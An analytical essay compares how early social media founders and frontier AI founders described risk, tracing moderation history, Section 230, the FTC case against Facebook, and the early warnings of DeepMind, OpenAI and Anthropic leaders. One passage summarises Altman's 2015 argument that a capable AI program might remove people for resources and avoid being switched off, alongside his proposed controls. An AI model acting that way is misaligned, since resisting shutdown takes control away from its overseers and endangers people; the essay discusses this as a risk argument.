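# Social media founders, AI founders and what early warnings about risk imply

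## The comparison and the terms it needs

Social media companies run services on which people publish to one another. Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly came later. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The founders of the social media companies promised openness and connection, and mostly acknowledged serious harm only after it was public. Several AI founders said before they had anything to sell that their technology could cause a catastrophe. One hopeful inference is that people who see a danger early will do less damage, but people who have worked in these industries disagree about whether this is true.

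In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on digital safety at TikTok, recalls that people still celebrated social media platforms as a force for democracy in the early 2010s. Vykhrest then lists the crises that followed within a few years, including Russian election interference and incitement to violence in Myanmar and Kenya. On the AI side, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Fortune (2024) counted him among a group of AI executives who warn openly about the technology.

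Some of these founders draw the comparison themselves. In May 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told a Bloomberg conference that the company had tried to learn from earlier waves of technology. She said social media had done a lot of good, but "there were also a lot of harms that were caused by this technology." In the full remark, printed by Quartz, she added that it was hard to say whether "you could have anticipated those in advance." If nobody could have foreseen the harms, we can infer little about the early platform founders' character from their silence, and the AI founders may have given warnings partly because they had seen what happened with social media.

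Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team and left the company in 2019, thinks the industry has not learned from that example. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown in AI development and told Reuters that the industry was repeating the mistakes of the social media era (*Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media*, Claims Journal, 2026). He called it "unrealistic" to expect the industry to work things out without outside help. Anthropic and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation both help fund the institute he now directs, so he is not a complete outsider.

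The AI companies' record is a little better than he suggests, at least on timing. OpenAI introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in August 2026, about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and gave it teen accounts in 2024. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares these dates and suggests that public scrutiny of social media may have led the AI companies to act sooner. If so, the companies learned something from social media, though this would have little to do with what any founder feared in 2015.

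The social media companies compared here are Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021, and the owner of Instagram), Twitter (now X) and Google's YouTube, with TikTok included where relevant. The AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. The groups overlap. Meta and Google run huge platforms and also train frontier models. Musk co-founded OpenAI, bought Twitter in 2022, had xAI acquire it in March 2025, and then had his rocket company, SpaceX, acquire xAI in February 2026. SpaceX sets out this sequence in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

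Social media founders and AI founders do not divide cleanly into the naive and the worried, because the two groups overlap. The overlap is useful because it helps distinguish having seen harm from having prevented it. Meta had two decades of experience with platforms when Reuters reported in 2025 that an internal policy allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which suggests that experience alone is not enough to prevent such policies.

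### Governing a platform and governing a model

Platform governance means the rules, staff, algorithms, outside bodies and laws that determine what a social media service shows, removes and is held accountable for. In *What is platform governance?* (2019), the political scientist Robert Gorwa uses the term to cover the relationships among platform companies, users, advertisers, governments and other political actors. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) adds the outsourcing firms, such as Accenture and TaskUs, that do much of the content review. A decision attributed to Facebook usually involves several of these parties.

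Content moderation is the part of this work that deals with particular posts. The company writes rules. Software and human reviewers check posts against those rules, and the company removes, labels or keeps the posts they identify. Meta publishes roughly 80 pages of such rules, according to Carozza and Nossel in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (2025). Both sit on the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta created to review its decisions about speech.

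Most posts break no rule, so moderation alone doesn't determine which ones people see. The big platforms use engagement-based ranking, in which software orders the feed by how likely each post is to get clicks, comments, shares or viewing time. A post can therefore do harm at scale without any moderator having made a mistake, because the software predicted that people would react to it and ranked it highly.

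Vykhrest writes that social media amplified what users made, whereas frontier AI systems generate, decide and act. The questions for an AI developer are therefore what a model can do, how to test it and who can use it. Frontier AI governance is the set of internal rules, corporate structures, outside checks and laws that settle those questions. "Frontier" has no fixed technical threshold; the World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), defines it by capability, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because few firms develop frontier AI, the law can keep track of their work without a large expansion of the state. Early platform regulators had a harder task because millions of users produced the material at issue.

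The AI founders worried most about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, including extinction. A developer's main written response is a safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. For instance, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the framework might forbid its release until certain protections are in place. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Dario Amodei has said that it helped prompt OpenAI and Google to follow.

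Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that the most meaningful laws on AI testing, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, rely mainly on self-assessment. This is a weak point, because the company picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour, runs the test and publishes the framework. Belli also notes that outsiders can study a social media feed by collecting what it shows, at least on public profiles, while only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot. This difference will matter whenever the evidence on the two industries looks uneven.

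Carozza and Nossel call the AI companies' content rules "paper-thin", and in late 2025 Meta's policy for its AI was just over three pages long. Page counts somewhat understate AI companies' control over content, because a developer shapes a model's answers largely in training. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on a set of written principles, an approach it calls Constitutional AI. The two fields also increasingly overlap. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Reyl and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules for material made with AI.

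### Section 230

American law may treat the two kinds of company differently. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally can't sue Facebook. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a company doesn't take on liability by moderating.

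The Congressional Research Service, in *Section 230* (2024), lists exceptions to this protection for federal criminal law, intellectual property and certain sex trafficking claims, among others. A service also loses its immunity if it "materially contributes" to what makes the content illegal. Most courts have held that a ranking algorithm does not do this so long as it treats the harmful post like any other. Claims that a service is defectively designed have had mixed results.

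Much of the value of an immunity lies in getting out of a lawsuit early, so procedure matters almost as much as substance. In August 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *California v. Meta* that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to grant it immunity. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that smaller services will now have to pay for long cases they would eventually win.

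Whether any of this covers a chatbot is unsettled. A chatbot's answer looks like the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect, and Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely expect no immunity for it. In *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Congressional Research Service describes the opposing argument that a model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine assembles snippets. It expects results to vary with the product and the claim. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California took a similarly case-by-case approach in March 2026 to Meta's use of AI to enhance advertisements, treating it as a question of fact whether Meta had contributed enough to the content to lose protection.

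Social media platforms grew under legal protection from liability that AI developers can't count on. If AI developers turn out to be more careful, fear of jury verdicts could explain it as well as early fear of extinction does.

### Charters, votes and the prospectus

A founder's beliefs reach a company's conduct through its legal structure, and three features of that structure come up repeatedly.

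The first is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its chosen purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This leaves the directors much discretion, since the structure permits them to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify when they should.

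Founder voting control determines who can replace those directors. Companies create it by issuing special shares with extra votes, so that a founder can sell most of the company and still run it. SpaceX's founder shares carry ten votes each, and the company told investors in June 2026 that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after its share sale. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta by the same method. Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual. A single share, held by a company that its seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the general vote, while a separate trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. Founders with this much power can't easily claim that shareholders forced them to act as they did. It is also hard for anyone to make a careless founder be careful.

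A prospectus, or S-1, is the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. It includes a long list of risk factors. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 pages, by Nolan's count, and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which makes it unusually good evidence of what a company will formally state. But the threat of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list every conceivable risk, so a risk's inclusion is poor evidence that it troubles the founders' consciences.

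### From a statement to an avoided harm

For an early warning to make the world safer, five things have to happen in turn.

1. **Statement.** A founder says, publicly or in a document that later comes to light, that the product could do harm.
2. **Belief.** The founder actually thinks so.
3. **Rule or resource.** The belief becomes something the company has to live with, such as a written policy, a safety team or a reserved share of computing power.
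4. **Behaviour when the rule is costly.** The company keeps to it when a rival is ahead or a large customer objects.
5. **Harm avoided.** People come to less harm than they otherwise would have.

The first two links concern whether the founders meant what they said, and the other three concern whether their sincerity changed anything. A "yes" to one question doesn't settle the other. Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about sincerity. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that would be too great a sacrifice for anyone who didn't hold the belief. Most founders' warnings start out closer to cheap talk, but that doesn't prove the founders were insincere.

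A warning may be unlikely to prevent harm even if each step that follows it is likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the statement succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. The probability that a warning ends in an avoided harm is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

Insiders report the most strain in turning rules into behaviour. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This is one person's testimony, but it deserves some weight because Anthropic's staff take the danger unusually seriously, so Sharma is describing sincere people under pressure. There is also evidence that Anthropic's rules affect what it does. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance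 or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company that didn't take its rules seriously would probably have found a way to keep the government as a customer.

The last link is the hardest to observe. Social media's harms have left court records and settlements, including one of $18 billion that Meta agreed with US states in the summer of 2026. No catastrophe from AI has occurred so far, but that fits good safeguards about as well as it fits a risk that was small or hasn't matured. The World Internet Conference concedes that the conditions that could trigger such an event remain poorly understood. Founders may also have warned about one harm and produced another. Siegel's list of harms to children includes suicide, psychosis and a loss of critical thinking, and a founder could have worried about human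 extinction for a decade without writing a rule about any of them.

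## 2004 to 2015: how social media founders described their companies

Early social media companies wrote many rules about particular harms, but their founders said very little about harm the product itself might do. People who remember only the founders' speeches tend to wrongly conclude that the companies noticed no harms.

Facebook adopted its mission some years after it launched. According to the advertising firm AdParlor, the company called its site "an online directory that connects people through social networks at colleges" in 2004 and "a social utility" in 2006. The journalist Patricia Sellers, in *What Mark Zuckerberg Was Doing the Last Time the Fed Raised Rates* (2015), recalls Zuckerberg saying in summer 2006 that the company hadn't originally planned to expand. He was 22 and had recently opened the site to high school students.

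By February 2009, Facebook (2009) gave its mission as "making the world more open and connected". The company set out its reasoning in its published principles, where it wrote that openness would "create greater understanding and connection" and that only law, technology and changing social norms should limit it. Zuckerberg repeated the phrase in *An Open Letter from Facebook Founder Mark Zuckerberg* late that year, when the site had 350 million users. At the time of the 2012 share sale, he told investors in *Facebook IPO* (2012) that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" and had always existed for this mission. That claim is hard to reconcile with Facebook's start as a college directory, but it may have been sincere, since people often work out what they are doing after they have started.

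Dick Costolo, Twitter's chief executive, used the company's best-known slogan, "the free speech wing of the free speech party", at a conference in San Francisco in October 2011. It is usually attributed to Tony Wang, who ran Twitter's British business and used it in March 2012. *Twitter chief* (2011), by the privacy blogger Dissent, reproduces a Telegraph report in which Costolo credits the line to the company's general counsel, who at the time was Alexander Macgillivray. Berrien's *Twitter CEO* reports that Jack Dorsey, a co-founder, later called it a joke. The slogan nevertheless fitted Twitter's policy. From 2009 the preamble to its rules promised not to censor users "except in limited circumstances", and in January 2011 Macgillivray successfully fought a gag order attached to a government demand for data about WikiLeaks.

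YouTube's founders said less about their beliefs. Their slogan was "Broadcast Yourself". After Google bought the company in October 2006, its policy was to leave legal videos up unless they broke the site's rules. Nicole Wong, the lawyer who took charge of those rules, later said that Google leaned towards free speech and also wanted "the largest possible audience to join".

In describing themselves, all three companies treated more sharing as good more or less by definition. Some staff were less sure that everyone would agree. Dave Willner, who wrote much of Facebook's first detailed rulebook, remarked that North Korea does not favour an open and connected world.

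### The first moderation rules

Wong's and Willner's recollections come from *The New Governors* (2018), the main scholarly history of this work, by the legal scholar Kate Klonick. Klonick interviewed the people who built the moderation systems at YouTube and Facebook, talked to moderators in India and Eastern Europe, and read leaked rulebooks. The executives were describing their own work several years later and probably made it sound somewhat better than it was, though much of what they remember is unflattering.

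In mid-2006 YouTube had sixty people reviewing the videos that users flagged. Ten of them formed a team called SQUAD, which worked in shifts around the clock from a one-page bulleted list of things to remove, such as animal abuse, visible blood, nudity and pornography. Within months the list had grown into a six-page booklet, and YouTube had begun making exceptions. When two videos of Saddam Hussein's execution appeared in December 2006, Wong's team kept the one of the hanging for its historical value and removed the one of the corpse. In 2007 the team removed a video of four men beating a prisoner, then restored it after learning that an Egyptian activist, Wael Abbas, had posted it to expose police abuse.

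Facebook's moderators had little guidance at first. Charlotte Willner, who moderated posts there before her husband Dave arrived, remembers being told to take down whatever "makes you feel bad in your gut". When Dave Willner joined a new team of about twelve in November 2009, the written rules still fitted on a page. He recalls a list of "things like Hitler and naked people" with no explanation, which he replaced with a rulebook of roughly 15,000 words.

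Klonick describes this as a move from standards to rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. A standard can fit each case well if the people applying it agree on what it means. Facebook's first moderators did, because most of them were recent American graduates much like the site's users. But Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and another in Hyderabad, with an outsourcing partner, in 2010. Willner responded by writing rules about things a stranger could see in a picture. You can't tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, he said, but you can tell them to delete photos of orange hats. Jud Hoffman, who led the policy team, took the same approach to threats. Moderators removed any post that specified three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a target.

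The approach was tested by accident in India. Trainers gave new moderators there a list of observable signs that a picture was too sexual, but the list still ended with a general instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, the moderators were deleting pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

A hierarchy developed to enforce the rules. Most flagged posts went to moderators in call centres in countries such as the Philippines, India and Ireland. Supervisors checked samples of their decisions and handled urgent reports such as suicide threats, and lawyers and policy staff at headquarters settled the hard questions. By 2016 Facebook's users were flagging over a million items a day, most of which broke no rule.

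The companies automated some of the work. They came to use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system, to detect known images of child sexual abuse. It turns a picture grey, divides it into a grid and gives each square a number. Together, the numbers form a signature that can still be matched after small alterations to the picture. Software can then check a new upload against the signatures of known illegal images before anyone sees it. Klonick counts about 720,000 such images. YouTube's Content ID does something similar for copyrighted material that its owners have registered, and spam filters learn from the messages that users report.

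Harassment got much less attention, at least on Twitter. Klonick found that Twitter, unlike YouTube and Facebook, developed no internal process for reviewing and removing posts. The company, now X, says in *Defending and respecting the rights of people using our service* that its Trust and Safety team dates to 2008, so somebody was presumably working on abuse, but Twitter's policy left them little to enforce. This changed after GamerGate, a 2014 campaign of rape and death threats against women in the video game industry. In 2015 Twitter banned revenge pornography and the promotion of violence against people for their race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. Vijaya Gadde, by then general counsel, wrote that free expression "means little" if people are too afraid to speak.

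The exceptions to Section 230 explain part of this unevenness, since companies could face legal action over abuse images and pirated films, but victims of harassment could rarely sue them. Klonick's view is that staff felt a real responsibility, but companies moderated mainly to protect advertising revenue, because disgusted users leave. That would also explain why they moderated spam, which the legal exceptions don't. The revenue motive works reasonably well against harms that drive people away, but not against those that keep them on the site.

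So the platforms had written rules and paid staff, the third step from a statement to an avoided harm, even though no founder had warned of the risks. A company can evidently start spending money on safety without a warning from its founders, though such a warning may affect which harms it looks for.

### News Feed

Almost everything in those rulebooks concerned bad posts or bad users. The product itself was discussed mainly when users protested against it, and the first large protest came in September 2006.

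Before News Feed launched on 5 September, Facebook was "essentially just a collection of disconnected profiles", according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016). Users had to visit a friend's page to see what that friend was doing. News Feed put friends' activity on each user's home page, which meant that news such as a break-up was now announced to a user's friends. According to Saylor Academy, hundreds of thousands of people mobilised against the feature within a day, and one group, "I Hate the News Feed, Turn It Off", passed a million members. Ruchi Sanghvi, the product manager, said about 10% of users threatened to leave or boycott the site, Fortune reported (2016).

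Zuckerberg's first reply began "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you", and added that Facebook hadn't taken away any privacy options. It was badly received, and three days later he wrote a proper apology, which the blog post *Facebook Eating Crow* (2006) reproduces in full. He said the company had done "a bad job of explaining what the new features were" and a worse one of giving users control over them. Engineers had spent two days building a page of settings that let people keep particular actions out of the feed. The company's press release quoted him as saying that users now had this control "just as they requested" (Facebook, 2006), but a million of them had asked for a way to turn the feed off.

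The apology was prompt and the new settings were useful, but the apology addressed only who could see what. The week had also shown how News Feed could spread anger through a crowd, even anger at News Feed itself. When a student joined a protest group, News Feed showed this to all of that student's friends and gave them a link to join too. Zuckerberg noticed this and said he was glad that it helped people find the groups and share their opinions. Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook’s News Feed is 10* reports that the company kept the feature because its data showed people using the site more than before.

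Facebook concluded from those figures that people liked News Feed despite their complaints, which was largely true, given how many stayed. But the figures also fit a less comfortable reading, that anger spreads easily through a feed and raises the numbers the company uses to measure success. This evidence was available in the feature's first week, though it would be unfair to expect a 22-year-old to have predicted the next decade's politics from it.

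The move from this feed to engagement-based ranking was gradual. Facebook already described News Feed in 2006 as "personalized to each user", so it involved some selection from the start. In 2009 Facebook redesigned the feed to show posts in real time. By 2016, according to Digital Trends, Zuckerberg was describing software designed to pick, from everything a user's friends had posted, what that user would find most important. Users could report individual posts to moderators but could not report a problem with the feed's order.

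In February 2009, after an outcry over its terms of use, Facebook offered users a vote on its governing documents, including its privacy principles. Simon Davies of Privacy International called the offer unprecedented but warned that "the devil will be in the detail". A vote would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users took part, which by the end of the year would have meant about 105 million people. The announcement also excluded the timing and launch of products, so users could not have used a vote to stop a product such as News Feed.

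### The Federal Trade Commission's case

On 29 November 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with Facebook over eight charges. The charges followed complaints from a coalition of consumer organisations and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. The FTC alleged that Facebook had told people they could keep their information private, then repeatedly let others see it.

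One charge concerned December 2009, when Facebook made public some information that users might have marked as private, including their lists of friends. The FTC said the company neither warned users nor asked their permission. In the slides *Improving user control on Facebook*, Facebook executives Allan, Schrage and colleagues (2009) had promised that month's changes would bring greater control and simpler privacy. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can add new settings while exposing information that the old ones hid.

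Another charge, which turned out to matter more, was that apps installed by a user's friends could collect posts the user had limited to "Friends Only". Facebook had built its app platform to work that way, so this involved no hackers or trolls, and nobody had to break a rule.

Under the settlement, Facebook had to get users' consent before overriding their privacy choices and undergo independent audits every two years for twenty years. It also had to run a programme to look for privacy risks in new and existing products. When the FTC made the order final on 10 August 2012, one of the four commissioners who voted, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented. He questioned whether a settlement in which Facebook expressly denied liability served the public. According to the FTC, he also worried that the order might not clearly cover everything said on Facebook's service.

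The order was narrower than its length suggests, because the FTC's case was about broken promises and Facebook had made no promise about what its ranking software would favour. Even on privacy, the order didn't restrain Facebook for long. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty over charges that it had violated the 2012 order.

### The Arab uprisings and the warnings of the time

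While the FTC was negotiating with Facebook, events in the Middle East seemed to support the founders' optimism. People at Iran's 2009 protests and Egypt's 2011 uprising shared live news and pictures on Twitter, and Fortune (2015) counted this among the best things about the service. Costolo took to calling Twitter a "global town square", according to Brookings' *An Offline Conversation with Twitter CEO Dick Costolo*, an account of his June 2013 talk.

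The uprisings turned a claim about a product into a political one and made the drawbacks of caution look serious. Wong's team had already nearly erased the evidence of an Egyptian police beating by enforcing a sensible rule against violence. In June 2009 YouTube had to change its guidelines to keep up a video of a dying Iranian protester. People who knew of these cases had good reason to fear removing too much, so the optimistic account deserves some respect.

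There was also evidence on the other side that year. In August 2011 rioters in England used social networks and BlackBerry messages to coordinate looting, and the home secretary, Theresa May, summoned company executives. In October, in the speech with the free speech slogan, Costolo replied that most of the tweets about the London riots had been about organising clean-ups. He may well have been right, but a small share of messages can do most of the damage, so the proportion of helpful tweets is a poor measure of harm.

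Many outside critics wanted the platforms to remove less content. Reason (2012), a libertarian magazine, asked how Twitter's decision to block a neo-Nazi account in Germany at the authorities' request fitted its self-image as a bastion of free speech. The Verge's *Tweets of rage* (2012), also concerned with suppressed speech, suggested that users' own discomfort was perhaps the only real check on Twitter's power over them. Privacy campaigners worried about exposure. A few writers challenged the larger story. Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) warned that personalised feeds would hide opposing views from people, and Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (2011) argued that dictators would use the internet too. Both books reached a much smaller audience than the pictures from Tahrir Square.

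### Which later harms were foreseeable

The FTC had already publicly described the leak of personal data through apps when the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data about the people who took it and about their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. When Facebook found out in 2015, it asked the firm to delete the data, but according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*, it apparently had no process for checking that the firm had done so. Zuckerberg's defence was that Kogan and the firm had deceived Facebook, which again put the blame on bad users. They may have deceived it, but they relied on access to friends' data that Facebook had provided.

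An early warning came in September 2012, when *Innocence of Muslims*, an American video that mocked Muhammad, set off riots abroad. YouTube temporarily blocked it in Libya and Egypt but kept it up elsewhere, even after the Obama administration asked the company to reconsider. Facebook's moderators watched the video and found nothing to remove, because their rule allowed attacks on a religion but not on its followers. Under that rule, "I hate Islam" could stay up but "I hate Muslims" could not. The legal writer Jeffrey Rosen praised both companies and noted that the link between the video and potential violence wasn't clear. That was a reasonable defence of leaving up one video, but both companies now knew that something posted in one country could inflame people in another. The rule the moderators applied covered only a post's wording, not how far it had spread or how tense things were in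 the places it reached.

Amplification is harder to judge. The mechanism was visible in 2006, and Pariser had described a version of it by 2011. But nobody had measured its effect on politics, and the most vivid example at that point was a crowd demanding more privacy, which was not a sinister cause.

The harm to teenagers that later reached the courts is the hardest to find in the record of these years. Facebook let in high school students early, but the protests and complaints were overwhelmingly about who could see people's information. Hardly any were about how much time young people would spend on the site or how they would feel afterwards. A founder who wanted to know about these effects would have needed evidence that didn't yet exist. Facebook was better placed than anyone to collect it, since by September 2006 it was already measuring use closely enough to see within days that an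 unpopular feature had made people spend more time on the site.

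## 2010 to 2023: how AI founders described the dangers of their own work

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic warned of harms ranging from human extinction to a flood of fake news articles. Their first warnings came with no rules, and most of the later ones came with rules that let the founders decide when to apply them.

### DeepMind and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do practically any intellectual task a person can. The company's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Hassabis and Legg had met at a lecture on AI safety. According to Executive Functions' *The many challenges of AI safety*, Legg gave the lecture and projected that by about 2030 AI systems would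 be cleverer than people and might start to threaten them.

NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates DeepMind's formation to 2010. The next year, Legg answered questions from Less Wrong, a website whose readers discuss AI risk. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that the AI had been built badly, and his answer covered only extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, so the range wasn't his estimate of the overall risk. He also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

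Legg proposed no rule to go with this. When the interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI safe before building it, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because nobody can make a thing safe without understanding how it will work. That is a reasonable argument, but it also suits anyone who wants to start building. He also worried that companies or governments might "secretly panic" about the danger and start an arms race.

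Legg had nothing obvious to gain from saying this to a small website, and he kept saying it in private. He likes job applicants to know what they are getting into. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that she took the job even though conversations with him had led her to worry about her children's future.

The first oversight structure came with DeepMind's sale to Google. On 26 January 2014, Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up a board to prevent abuse of the technology. According to Executive Functions, the founders also obtained a condition that Google would not use the technology for military purposes.

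The fullest account of the arrangement is Hal Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. One source described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that senior London barristers drew up before the sale. It gave the Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, and Google could not take over the technology on its own. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

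If Hodson's sources were right, the founders' belief about AGI had led them to secure a legal right against one of the world's richest companies. But the agreement offered protection only against Google, not against DeepMind, whose founders would be judging their own work. Outsiders couldn't check it either. The Guardian asked repeatedly about the board, and in January 2017, in an article that the Oxford Martin School reproduced, it reported that DeepMind would not say who was on it or whether it had met. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's long effort to win more independence.

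DeepMind was more open about an ordinary risk, that of handling patients' records in its work with British hospitals. When Suleyman set up a health division in 2016, he appointed an independent panel to review that work. The panel lasted only until Google absorbed the health team, a move Google announced in November 2018.

### Sam Altman's blog posts

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. At the time he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and was not developing AI.

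Altman argued that a capable enough program might remove people without any ill will, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Developers give a program a goal, and almost any goal could make use of resources that people are using. The program is also better placed to reach its goal if nobody switches it off. Altman added that programs often reach their goals in ways their developers did not predict, which he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab.

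In the second post, which a Less Wrong user reproduced with the first in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman called on governments to regulate AI. He wanted them to watch for groups making rapid progress and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain level of capability, developers might have to work on computers with no connection to the outside world, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let third parties review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents. He also wanted the rules to cause "minimal drag on innovation".

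These proposals were fairly specific for 2015, and much more specific than anything Zuckerberg had written about the risks of News Feed. Altman had no AI company at the time, so the rules he proposed would have applied to other people. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Dario Amodei).

### OpenAI's announcement and the founders' emails

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In 2014, Musk had told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the rest of the OpenAI team used much milder language in the announcement. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", and did not mention extinction.

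OpenAI's founders offered a nonprofit structure rather than a safety rule. A nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich, so in principle it can put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests. The founders also said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents. Ariel Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprints the press release, in which they hope to see AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's own site (2015) now omits "safely". That was the only word in the sentence that limited distribution, though its removal may have been just a copy edit.

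Readers can compare this announcement with the founders' emails to each other. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission, and both sides published old emails, which a reader collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Each side chose messages that helped its case, so the collection is good evidence that someone wrote a particular thing but weaker evidence of how much time the founders spent worrying about it.

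The private messages about the danger of AI largely match the public ones. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Altman would have had little reason to repeat invented fears in private, except that he was writing to a potential backer who he knew had the same fears.

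The same message shows how fear of AI became a reason to build it. In March, Altman had asked governments to regulate AI companies, and by May he was planning an AI company himself. He told Musk that the company would "aggressively support all regulation", but in June he advised delaying a public letter on regulation until the project was under way.

In November 2015 Altman privately told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' contracts would refer to this requirement. It would have been the first rule at any of these companies to cover each release. The founders did not mention it in the announcement three weeks later, so their public position on releases was less strict than their private plan.

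They were less candid about openness. In interviews that month, Musk and Altman presented wide access to AI as a protection. Altman argued that if many people had powerful systems, the good majority could restrain the occasional bad actor. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that both men kept asking who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, "as if it were a microwave". Somebody sent Musk the post on 2 January 2016, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour that if unsafe AI were easier to build than safe AI, and could improve itself very fast, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build it. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. It was "totally OK to not share the science", he wrote, though sharing it was right for now "for recruitment purposes", and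 Musk answered "Yup".

This is the clearest gap between what the founders said in public and in private, although it didn't last. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to Wired's fact checker that allowed for holding back "a potentially dangerous technology". Sutskever's position is also reasonable. But the founders had not disclosed that the openness they advertised was temporary and partly a way to hire people.

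OpenAI's funding was also smaller than it appeared. Brockman's draft gave a figure of $100 million, but Musk told him to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. As a nonprofit, OpenAI eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to company figures in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

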